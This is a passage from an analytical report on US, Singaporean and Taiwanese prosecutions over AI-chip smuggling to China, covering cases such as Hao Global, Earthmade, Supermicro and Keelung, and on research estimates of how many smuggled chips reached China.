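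ALX's declared customers were shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Investigators compared export records, business records and company websites, and found at least 21 shipments to those countries, the latest in December 2024. None of the declared customers had paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. A freight forwarder that receives expensive hardware without paying for it is presumably holding it for somebody else, so a mismatch between consignee and payer is a strong lead. But a customs officer is unlikely to notice it, because the export papers name the consignee while a bank holds the payment records.

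In the week before the announcement, agents searched the company's office and seized both defendants' phones. Prosecutors say the two had exchanged messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. If the messages are that explicit, they would greatly help prove willfulness.

The department gave no chip count. At roughly $30,000 for an H100, "tens of millions of dollars" could mean about 700 to 3,000 chips, or fewer if much of the value was other technology. The October 2022 start date is also approximate. Prosecutors say ALX was founded shortly after that month's export rule, so the first shipment must have come somewhat later.

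### Janford Realtor, Tampa

On 19 November 2025 agents arrested four people over exports through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never taken part in a property transaction. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled it (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). The indictment alleges that Ho, Li and Jing Chen found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company (summarised in Fortune, 2025). Brian Raymond allegedly supplied Nvidia chips through his electronics firm in Alabama.

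Prosecutors describe four attempted exports, two of which succeeded. In those two, the group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The department didn't say how many H100s each supercomputer contained. If it was eight, the failed exports contained 130 chips with the computing capacity of about 130 H100s, compared with 126 for the 400 older A100s. Law enforcement would then have stopped about half of the computing capacity that the group tried to export.

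Press accounts blur this distinction. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that the group successfully shipped at least 50 H200s, along with the H100s and the supercomputers. The Justice Department says law enforcement disrupted those exports, and it is asking the court for forfeiture of the 50 H200s. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the defendants made nearly $4 million. The department describes $3.89 million, evidently the same money, as wire transfers from China that funded the scheme. Most of it probably went on hardware, since BIS valued a batch of A100s in the Houston case at about $7,800 each, and 400 A100s would cost $3.1 million at that price.

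Prosecutors charged Ho with 18 counts, Raymond with 12, and Li and Chen with four each. The counts cover export violations, smuggling, money laundering and conspiracy. Each export or laundering count carries up to 20 years in prison, and each smuggling count up to 10. The cases against all four were at the charging stage in November 2025.

A supplier should be suspicious when a property company orders supercomputers. Ho tried in May to rename his company "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13. But prosecutors say that one supplier, Raymond, was part of the conspiracy. Whoever sold Raymond the chips would have had to catch the problem in his sales, and that seller was dealing with an electronics firm in Alabama rather than a property company. Raymond was also known in the legitimate industry. Corvex, an AI cloud company, had used him as a consultant and was about to employ him,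 but it told Fortune that it had withdrawn the offer.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper, Houston

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The pleas became public in December, when prosecutors announced a wider investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

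The department doesn't say how much of the $160 million was completed exports and how much was attempts. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, reports that Hao Global sold $160 million worth of chips to Chinese businesses, but one order shows that sales and deliveries can differ widely. In January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order, according to court documents described by The Wire China. The order was for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards on which Nvidia mounts eight chips for installation in a server, carrying a total of 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu and Lenovo then agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards, or 256 chips.

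At Lenovo's price of about $23,000 a chip, the full $160 million would buy around 6,900 chips, and the $50 million traced to China would buy about 2,200. The number of chips actually exported could be lower than either figure, since some of the money may have paid for chips that never left the country. It could also be above 2,200, because Hsu may have received Chinese money through front companies that investigators have not traced.

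Prosecutors also charged two men who allegedly handled hardware for a Hong Kong logistics company, one of the buyers behind Hsu's purchases. Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, faces a charge of conspiracy to smuggle. His workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, faces a charge of conspiracy to violate export controls. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn affidavit by the BIS agent on the case, sets out the evidence against Yuan. Such an affidavit only has to show probable cause for an arrest, a much lower standard than a jury would apply.

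The affidavit gives the fullest public account of how agents stopped a shipment. In March 2025 a Houston company, evidently Hao Global, bought chips that agents traced to a warehouse firm in the New York area. On 10 May a representative of that firm told the agents that 14 pallets were in New Jersey and 26 more were on the way. Two days later an undercover agent watched two men stick Sandkyan labels over Nvidia's. One of the men said this was for "export purposes". BIS then removed the goods.

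The buyers assumed that the undercover agent had stolen the cargo. One offered $1 million for its return, about 3 percent of its value, on the condition that it was inspected first. Yuan allegedly arranged six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. They checked the boxes on 27 May, and the $1 million arrived in a Houston account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the cargo the next morning, BIS agents formally detained it.

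Agents found the pallets by tracing one buyer's purchases and talking to a person at the warehouse. Only afterwards, they searched the government's export database for the New York shipper that was due to receive the pallets. Since 12 March, the shipper had been declaring similar cargo as "adapters" that needed no licence, bound for an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. Agents also found a bill of lading that listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the consignee for 23 such "adapters", which they believe were Nvidia chips. The false description had apparently worked for two months, even though the filings were already in a government database.

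Fox values the hardware detained in New Jersey at about $30.3 million. It included 91 H200 baseboards (728 chips), 20 A100 baseboards (160 chips), 31 Supermicro servers, 23 baseboards that agents could not identify because of the altered labels, and a batch of separate H200 cards. The unidentified baseboards may be A100 boards, because the inspectors' packing list shows 43 A100 modules, which matches the 20 known A100 baseboards plus the 23 unidentified ones. The number of separate H200 cards is less certain. BIS recorded 14 boxes of 10, but the alleged conspirators mentioned 100 cards belonging to another owner in a document they wrote afterwards. If every server and unidentified baseboard held eight chips, the total would be a little over 1,400.

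At least some of the goods in this $30.3 million may have been unconnected to Hsu, because papers that agents recovered in the warehouse listed a Massachusetts retailer as a seller and an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. Subtracting the $30.3 million from Hsu's $160 million therefore would not give the value of what got through. The same Hong Kong company appears to have used several American buyers at once.

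A second seizure relied on one of Yuan's employees, who was cooperating with agents and told them on 28 May that boxes of Nvidia chips were in the company's Virginia office. Agents followed the shipment to another New Jersey warehouse, where the papers listed a German company as the customer. After their visit, the destination on the papers changed to Taiwan. BIS detained the shipment on 6 June, two days before it was due to fly, and found 85 A100s worth about $663,000. The two seizures total about $31 million. The Justice Department says Gatekeeper seized more than $50 million in GPUs, so the remaining $19 million or so must come from seizures the affidavit doesn't describe.

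Much of the case against Yuan rests on translated chat messages. When a co-conspirator asked him to stop the inspectors from mentioning China, he answered "Alright". After the goods were detained, he also joined discussions about presenting his company as the customer, at one point warning that altered documents would look "quite obvious". A jury could read that warning as advice on how to lie more convincingly. His lawyers could argue that he was objecting to the lie and cite another message in which he said the company's reply should be "based on the facts". They may also question the motives of the cooperating employee, who is seeking permanent residency, although Fox states that the employee is not helping in return for money or leniency.

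### The ruling on White House records

The main reported dispute over evidence in these cases was in Houston and concerned what prosecutors had to give the defence. On 8 December 2025, hours after the Justice Department announced the Gatekeeper charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted customers in China. Defence lawyers have argued that the administration's dealings with Nvidia and China may help prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*.

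Kenneth Hoyt, the federal judge in the case, initially required prosecutors to produce internal administration material on the policy. He reversed himself on 15 June 2026, deciding that the Justice Department had met its duty to disclose evidence without handing over nonpublic White House communications, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The same order delayed the trial. The decision did not exclude any of the prosecution's evidence. It spared prosecutors from choosing between opening White House files to the defence and defying a court order, which could have put the case at risk. Bloomberg describes the reversal as applying "at least for now", so the question could return.

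Prosecutors have the stronger legal argument. They say that nobody had a licence for these chips when the alleged scheme took place in 2025, and a later change of policy does not supply one. Even the new policy requires approval to sell to a vetted customer, whereas the alleged scheme involved sending relabelled boxes to a concealed one. Internal messages that a defendant never saw are also weak evidence of whether he knew his conduct was illegal. Trump's public statements may still help the defence. Prosecutors have called sending H200s to China a threat to national security, and jurors may wonder why the president then allowed it. Bloomberg Tax reports that Hoyt postponed the trial without setting a new date.

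Hsu's guilty plea does not depend on that trial. He pleaded guilty under the smuggling law, which carries up to 10 years in prison, half the maximum under the Export Control Reform Act. His sentencing hearing was set for 18 February 2026. His company faced probation and a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence. No sentence for either seems to have been reported.

### Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles

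In the largest and most recent of the four cases, agents arrested Greg Lui, the 38-year-old owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). A grand jury had indicted him two days before the arrest for smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail as a flight risk.

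Prosecutors say Lui and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024, giving the manufacturers false documents that named users in Malaysia and Singapore. Freight companies then sent the machines to China. The chips included A100s and H100s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The government has not named the server makers. In *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, Kovar (2026) found a wide range of Supermicro-based machines and one Dell model on Earthmade's website, but that shows only what the company advertised.

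The clearest transaction is an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. A packing list showed them travelling from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors allege that soon afterwards one of Lui's co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. The Los Angeles Times does not explain why the co-conspirator sent the email or whether the official acted on it. If the email is genuine, a Malaysian official knew about this diversion long before Lui's arrest.

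If every server cost as much as those 27 and held eight H100s, $300 million would represent about 1,070 servers and 8,500 chips. This estimate is rough. Servers with A100s were probably cheaper, which would raise the number of servers, but the number would be lower if prosecutors used the prices that Chinese buyers paid. Prosecutors describe the $300 million as the value of servers that Lui smuggled and give no separate figure for failed attempts. No seizure of hardware has been reported.

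Kovar reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. These payments came from a country on Earthmade's declared route, unlike ALX, which was paid from China and Hong Kong for goods declared for Southeast Asia. A bank that compared the payer's country with the shipping destination would therefore have seen nothing odd about Earthmade's payments. To notice a problem, it would have had to ask why a shipping company was paying for the servers. Prosecutors cite bank records and emails, but the public accounts don't explain how investigators first learned of Lui.

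The recipient of the machines is also unclear. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government, and the Los Angeles Times attributes the same claim to the indictment. But Kovar describes the recipient of the 27 servers only as a buyer based in China. Prosecutors need to prove an unlicensed export, which does not require showing that the customer was the Chinese government.

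### The four cases compared

| | ALX Solutions | Janford Realtor | Hao Global and Gatekeeper | Earthmade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Two people charged, August 2025 | Four people charged, November 2025 | Hsu and company pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan charged, trial delayed as of June 2026 | Lui charged, September 2026 |
| Chips | H100s and others | A100, H100, H200 | H100 and H200; A100s also seized | A100 and H100 |
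| Shipped | Tens of millions of dollars' worth, alleged | 400 A100s, alleged | Part of the $160 million, which includes attempts | More than $300 million, alleged |
| Stopped | None reported | Ten H100 systems and 50 H200s | $30.3 million of hardware, plus 85 A100s | None reported |
| Transit countries | Singapore, Malaysia | Malaysia, Thailand | Singapore, Malaysia, Canada | Malaysia, Singapore |
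| Money traced | $1 million in one payment, and others | $3.89 million | More than $50 million | More than $176 million |
| Longest maximum on one count | 20 years | 20 years | Hsu 10, Gong 10, Yuan 20 | 20 years |
| Sentence | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Alleged start to charges | At most 34 months | 26 months | At most 12 months for Hsu | 33 to 45 months |

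In each case, an American company allegedly bought chips or servers for a customer in China and used false paperwork to hide the destination, with Malaysia as one of the transit countries. All the chips are Hopper generation or older. Chinese dealers were already selling Blackwell servers in volume by mid-2025, so these prosecutions mostly concern an earlier stage of the trade.

The delays in the table are measured from the alleged start of each scheme. Janford's conspiracy allegedly began in September 2023, but its first completed export came in October 2024 at the earliest, about 13 months before the arrests. In Houston, agents seized hardware within eight months of Hsu's first exports. Lui's case probably took the longest, though ALX's could have taken slightly longer if Lui's first shipment came at the very end of 2023. Lui's company received its last known payment from the Malaysian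 shippers in October 2024, nearly two years before the indictment. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that prosecutors say the conspiracy lasted until at least mid-August, apparently of 2026. Any servers that reached China in early 2024 could have been running for more than two and a half years by the time he was arrested.

Statutory maximums are poor predictors of how long a defendant will serve. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* gives Lui's exposure as 50 years, the sum of 20, 20 and 10 for his three counts. A judge can let the terms run at the same time, and has to consider sentencing guidelines that usually lead to much less than the maximum. Hsu's sentence, once known, will be a better indication of the prison time others may face than the totals in the press releases.

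The four cases total roughly half a billion dollars, including Hsu's unsuccessful attempts, and most of that comes from Earthmade and Hao Global. In the separate Supermicro case, prosecutors say that one Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. That figure covers everything the company bought. Prosecutors separately allege that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, about the same amount as in the four cases combined.

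## March to November 2026: the Supermicro and Keelung indictments

In the four reseller cases, the defendants allegedly deceived the companies that sold them the hardware. In 2026 prosecutors in New York and in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, brought two cases in which people inside the companies selling the hardware allegedly helped. Unlike the reseller cases, both involve Blackwell chips.

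The New York case is much larger. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Supermicro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan Liaw, 71, co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang, 53, was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei Sun, 44, was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

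Each man faced three conspiracy charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Conspiring to violate export control law carries up to 20 years in prison. The other two charges, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, carry up to five years each. Prosecutors did not charge a completed export, so they do not have to trace a particular server to its buyer. Sun has since pleaded guilty, and the allegations against Liaw and Chang are unproven.

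### How the scheme allegedly worked

The conspiracy began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. BIS announced its ban on the A800 and H800 that month. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, then told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro in the company's own name.

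Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repackage them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The servers held H100s, H200s and B200s, and nobody had a licence to export them to China.

Such an order also needed approval inside Supermicro. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives wrote false records and messages to persuade the compliance staff that Company-1 would use the servers itself. They allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss with one another how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them.

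The indictment does not identify Company-1 or the customers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Some of the evidence against Liaw is his own messages, which Fortune (2026) quotes from the indictment. In March, apparently in 2025, an executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." The timing fits the arrests in Singapore at the end of February. Liaw tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent him a Justice Department press release about more smuggling arrests, probably those in the ALX case, and he replied with a string of sobbing emojis.

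Prosecutors have to show that Liaw acted willfully, and neither exchange is a confession. His lawyers could say that he reassured the executive because he believed the sales were legal, and that he sent the emojis out of dismay at someone else's crime. They will find it harder to explain why he kept working with Chang and Sun after both warnings, as prosecutors say he did.

### $2.5 billion bought and $510 million diverted

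Company-1's purchases from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion, a figure that news reports often give as the size of the smuggling case. Prosecutors have valued only the diversion between late April and mid-May 2025, which they put at $510 million or more. They have not said how much of the other $2 billion was also diverted, so any estimate of the size of the trade has to include an assumption about it.

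The $510 million is probably well below the full amount. It covers about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted two years, and it counts only servers assembled in the United States. Prosecutors say the defendants staged "thousands" of dummy servers in place of machines that had already left for China. An eight-chip server cost very roughly $300,000 outside China at the time, so 2,000 such servers would be worth about $600 million. But nothing public shows that Company-1 sent on everything it bought, so $2.5 billion is best treated as an upper limit for this one customer.

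At the same price, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. Company-1's purchases averaged about $24 million a week over two years, while the alleged diversions that spring averaged about $170 million a week. The defendants seem to have been working to a deadline. One message in the indictment, quoted by Fortune, read, "Let us run fast before May 13!" The date probably refers to a Biden-era rule, due to apply from mid-May 2025, that would have extended licence requirements to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the rule just before it took effect.

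Company-1 was too big a customer for Supermicro to overlook. It accounted for about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China (2026).

### Why the inspections allegedly failed

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious. As Company-1's orders grew, the staff put holds on shipments and began audits, the first in late 2024, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and agreed with Company-1's executives on what the auditors would be allowed to see. He also allegedly helped produce false leases, because Company-1 had to show that it had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

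In August 2025 Supermicro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. According to prosecutors, the real servers were already in China, and the auditors saw non-working replicas. An audit that only counts machines and reads their labels can't detect such replicas. The auditors would have had to switch some of the servers on, or open them and look for the chips. They could also have asked why a company that had spent billions of dollars on servers was keeping them unused in a warehouse. Smugglers had already relabelled machines to fool inspectors by 2024.

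The Commerce Department carried out its own end-use check in December 2025. To prepare for it, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed some of the August dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and boxes, and repacked everything in Supermicro's packaging. They presumably changed the labels because the officials would check a different list of serial numbers. Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit, according to The Indian Express.

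It is unclear whether this deception worked, because prosecutors call it an attempt to pass the inspection and don't say what the officer concluded. Surveillance cameras had recorded the two men at work, and the indictment followed about three months later. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the scheme had deceived "both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*).

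Both checks also came too late to stop the shipments. The servers sent in the spring had left about three months before the August audit and about seven months before the Commerce visit. An inspector who spotted the dummies immediately could have helped convict someone and block further sales, but the servers would still have been in China.

### The three defendants

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and the court released him on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to begin on 2 November. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that in June his lawyer told the court a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro for documents, and the judge moved the trial to March 2027.

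The lawyer argued that the company's response could contain material helpful to the defence. For example, records showing that other managers knew about Company-1 and approved the sales might support a claim that Liaw thought the sales were lawful. The same records could damage Supermicro.

Sun also pleaded not guilty in April, but on 8 October 2026 he changed his plea and admitted four counts. Three match the original conspiracy charges, and the fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. The terms of his plea agreement with prosecutors are not public, so it isn't known whether he has promised to testify. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, about six months after Liaw's trial is due to start. Prosecutors often ask for a late date when they want a defendant to testify first, so the judge can take the testimony into account.

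Sun's plea makes him the first person convicted in the case. But American courts generally don't let a jury treat one defendant's plea as proof of another's guilt, so whether it helps prosecutors against Liaw depends on whether Sun testifies. He could explain who ordered the dummies and how much Liaw knew about them. The defence would argue that he is testifying to get a shorter sentence.

Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reported that he had still not appeared in court as of late November 2026. He is a citizen of Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. If he is there, American prosecutors may never be able to try him.

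### Supermicro's response

The indictment does not name Supermicro or Nvidia as a defendant. Supermicro (2026) said it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun on the day the indictment became public. Liaw resigned from the board soon afterwards. The next day the company's shares fell roughly 30 percent from the previous close, to about $21.60, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. In his letter, Liang called the company a victim of "elaborate schemes".

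That description is consistent with the indictment, in which the compliance staff are among the people the defendants deceived. Prosecutors have so far chosen not to charge Supermicro, but that doesn't clear the company. American law allows them to charge a company for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, and Supermicro earned the revenue from these sales.

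In April, Supermicro's board opened an investigation led by two independent directors, with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. It ended on 20 August 2026. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the investigators found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. They also found no evidence that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy, but did not say what they had done.

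These findings are narrow. Liaw, the most senior person accused, was no longer a manager. A finding that Supermicro sold nothing to banned buyers is consistent with prosecutors' allegation that every diverted server first went to a company that was allowed to buy it. Apart from the transactions in the indictment, the investigators looked at only "a selection" of the other customers who bought restricted products. Supermicro has published few details, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the work was.

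In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. If the indictment is right, the scheme was already under way at the time of that review.

The official inquiries continue. The grand jury subpoena asked for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission has asked for records about customers, including Company-1. The Journal reported in November that FBI agents had recently questioned at least one person about Supermicro's top executives. Investigators ask such questions in many cases that lead to no further charges.

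### The Keelung case

On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting servers to China. The fullest account is the Associated Press story *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reported eight that evening, but later reports agree on nine.

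The case concerns 130 servers with B300s, a newer Blackwell chip than the B200. According to The Straits Times, the buyers ordered them from Supermicro, supposedly for a data centre in Taiwan. Prosecutors say 74 reached China. Of these, 50 went through Indonesia and 16 went directly. The other eight went to Japan, where some of the defendants had set up a company, and then through Hong Kong. The remaining 56 are still in Taiwan after an attempt to export them failed. Some defendants also allegedly built fake websites and falsified information to get around the controls.

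A B300 server normally holds eight chips, so the whole order would have contained 1,040 chips, of which 592 allegedly reached China and 448 did not. Nvidia rates the B300 at roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times the dense 8-bit operations per second of an H100, so the 592 chips would equal about 1,350 to 1,500 H100e. This is roughly a tenth of the computing power that $510 million would buy in the New York case, or less if many of the New York servers held B200s.

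Prosecutors describe the Nvidia manager as the "key figure" and say he was responsible for authorising the release of the B300s. They want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. His family name is also Chang, but he is not the Supermicro manager charged in New York.

The two Supermicro employees face charges of breach of trust and document forgery. Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, an employee who manages an employer's affairs commits breach of trust by violating that duty, for unlawful gain or to cause harm, and thereby causing the employer a loss. Forgery covers making a false document that could harm others. Prosecutors can prove either offence without showing that a server needed an American export licence.

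Singapore's prosecutors also rely on a domestic offence, but they accuse customers of deceiving a supplier. The Keelung defendants are employees accused of betraying the supplier they worked for, so prosecutors have to show that the company lost something, although it presumably received full price for the servers. This may be why the prosecutors' statement, quoted in Engadget's *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, accuses the defendants of "increasing corporate compliance costs". The defence could argue that a profitable sale is unlikely to have harmed the company.

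Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro described the two as former employees and said their arrests resulted from its cooperation with Taiwanese investigators. All nine defendants were at the charging stage in August 2026, and no plea or verdict seems to have been reported since.

### What an insider can do

A smuggler outside the supply chain has to satisfy whatever questions the seller asks, but an insider can influence which questions come up and who checks the answers. False papers don't have to be very convincing if the person approving the order already knows they are false. According to prosecutors, a director and a general manager at Supermicro worked to lift holds that compliance staff had placed, and the Nvidia manager could authorise the release of the chips.

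According to the prosecutors' document, a purchase of more than eight high-end AI servers requires company staff to visit the customer's site. The Keelung order was for 130, so either nobody made the visit or the order went ahead despite it. The eight servers that went through Japan were the most a customer could buy without a visit, which may be a coincidence.

Large diversions don't seem to require insiders. Prosecutors have not charged any supplier's employee in either the Singapore case, where the first charges concerned about $390 million worth of purchases, or the Earthmade case, which concerns more than $300 million. An insider may help a buyer purchase faster and keep buying after the seller becomes suspicious. Earthmade's owner allegedly took about two years to buy $300 million worth of servers, while Company-1 allegedly sent $510 million worth to China in about three weeks, several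 months after Supermicro had begun to audit it.

Two indictments are too few to show how common employee involvement is, and the number of cases could overstate or understate it. A large company keeps orders, compliance notes and emails that American prosecutors can demand, so an employee's part in a scheme may be easier to prove than a shell company's. But an employee who can choose the auditor may escape notice for longer. Supermicro's compliance staff doubted Company-1 enough to stop its shipments, and prosecutors say that two higher-ranking colleagues then worked to restart them.

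## June 2025 to April 2026: estimating how many chips reached China

Court cases and press investigations cover only the shipments that someone noticed, so any total for the whole trade has to include a guess about the rest. Three research groups published totals between June 2025 and April 2026. The most detailed, from Epoch AI, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the AI computing capacity inside China. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would be a secondary source of chips at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would have supplied more capacity than legal imports and Chinese factories combined.

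All three groups used Monte Carlo simulation. Researchers choose a range for each uncertain input, and a computer calculates the total many thousands of times, each time using a random value from every range. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. The method shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the total, but a badly chosen range can still make the estimate wrong.

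### Counting dealers: the estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist (2025) made the first estimate in the CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, with a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Their 2023 CNAS forecast had given a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled that year if Chinese actors made a concerted effort. The new median was about 11 times that number.

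Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of distributors by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 distributors, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of three Chinese online platforms. They allowed for half or double that number, a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each distributor sells 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

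It is possible to check the result by hand. For ranges this wide, the sensible midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

- Dealers: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75
- Chips per dealer per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,560
- Total: about 118,000 chips

The width of the published interval also follows from these two inputs. If both are lognormal, the usual choice for quantities that vary by multiples, their product has a 90 percent interval of about 19,000 to 745,000 chips, close to the 17,000 to 772,000 that Epoch AI lists for the model. About 85 percent of the spread (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale) comes from sales per dealer, so a better count of dealers would hardly narrow the interval.

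The gap between 118,000 and 140,000 probably comes mostly from a second smuggling route in the model. On this route, between one and ten real cloud companies in Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99 percent of them to China. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 63,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the dealers mattered in 2024, 20 percent that both routes did, and 5 percent that their whole framework was wrong. They may have given the second route too little weight, because the two largest alleged diversions to emerge since then each involve a single company that bought tens of thousands of chips.

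The weakest input is the upper end of sales per dealer. Grunewald and Fist's survey of press reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per dealer, which is the bottom of their range. With 75 dealers, that average gives 15,000 chips. They set the top of the range at 12,000 because reporters had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because professional smugglers may avoid reporters altogether. These are good reasons, but they don't show how many dealers work at that scale. They also expected their figures to understate the difficulties of smuggling, since they had concentrated on how large operations could succeed.

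Grunewald and Fist had one other source of evidence, the stock that Chinese sellers advertised. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. On one platform, the sellers who gave quantities averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives roughly 98,000 chips in December 2024. This figure is claimed stock at one moment, so it can't be compared directly with a year's sales. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

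### The extension to 2025

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extends the estimate by a year. Epoch AI credits the article to Aqib Zakaria and dates it to April 2025, but it discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026, so it must have appeared in spring 2026.

Zakaria kept the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, allowing for the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell chips and the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in sales. His median estimate for 2025 was 312,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000 before he raised the lower bound in response to the Supermicro charges.

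Zakaria's total for both years is 452,000 H100e, the sum of 140,000 and 312,000. This treats every chip from 2024 as equal to an H100, although the CNAS model assumed that about a third were weaker A100s. He calculated his interval for the total, about 194,000 to 1.3 million, by adding the two low ends and the two high ends. That overstates the uncertainty unless the estimates for both years are wrong in the same direction, which is quite possible because the second builds on the first.

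### Epoch AI's first method: dividing known cases by a detection rate

Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from diversions outside China and once from sales inside it. The diversion estimate starts from a table of alleged cases that leaves out attempts known to have failed. For Hao Global, the table counts only the 1,776 H100s that Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, believes reached China.

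| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia, Singapore | 10,000 | 10,000 |
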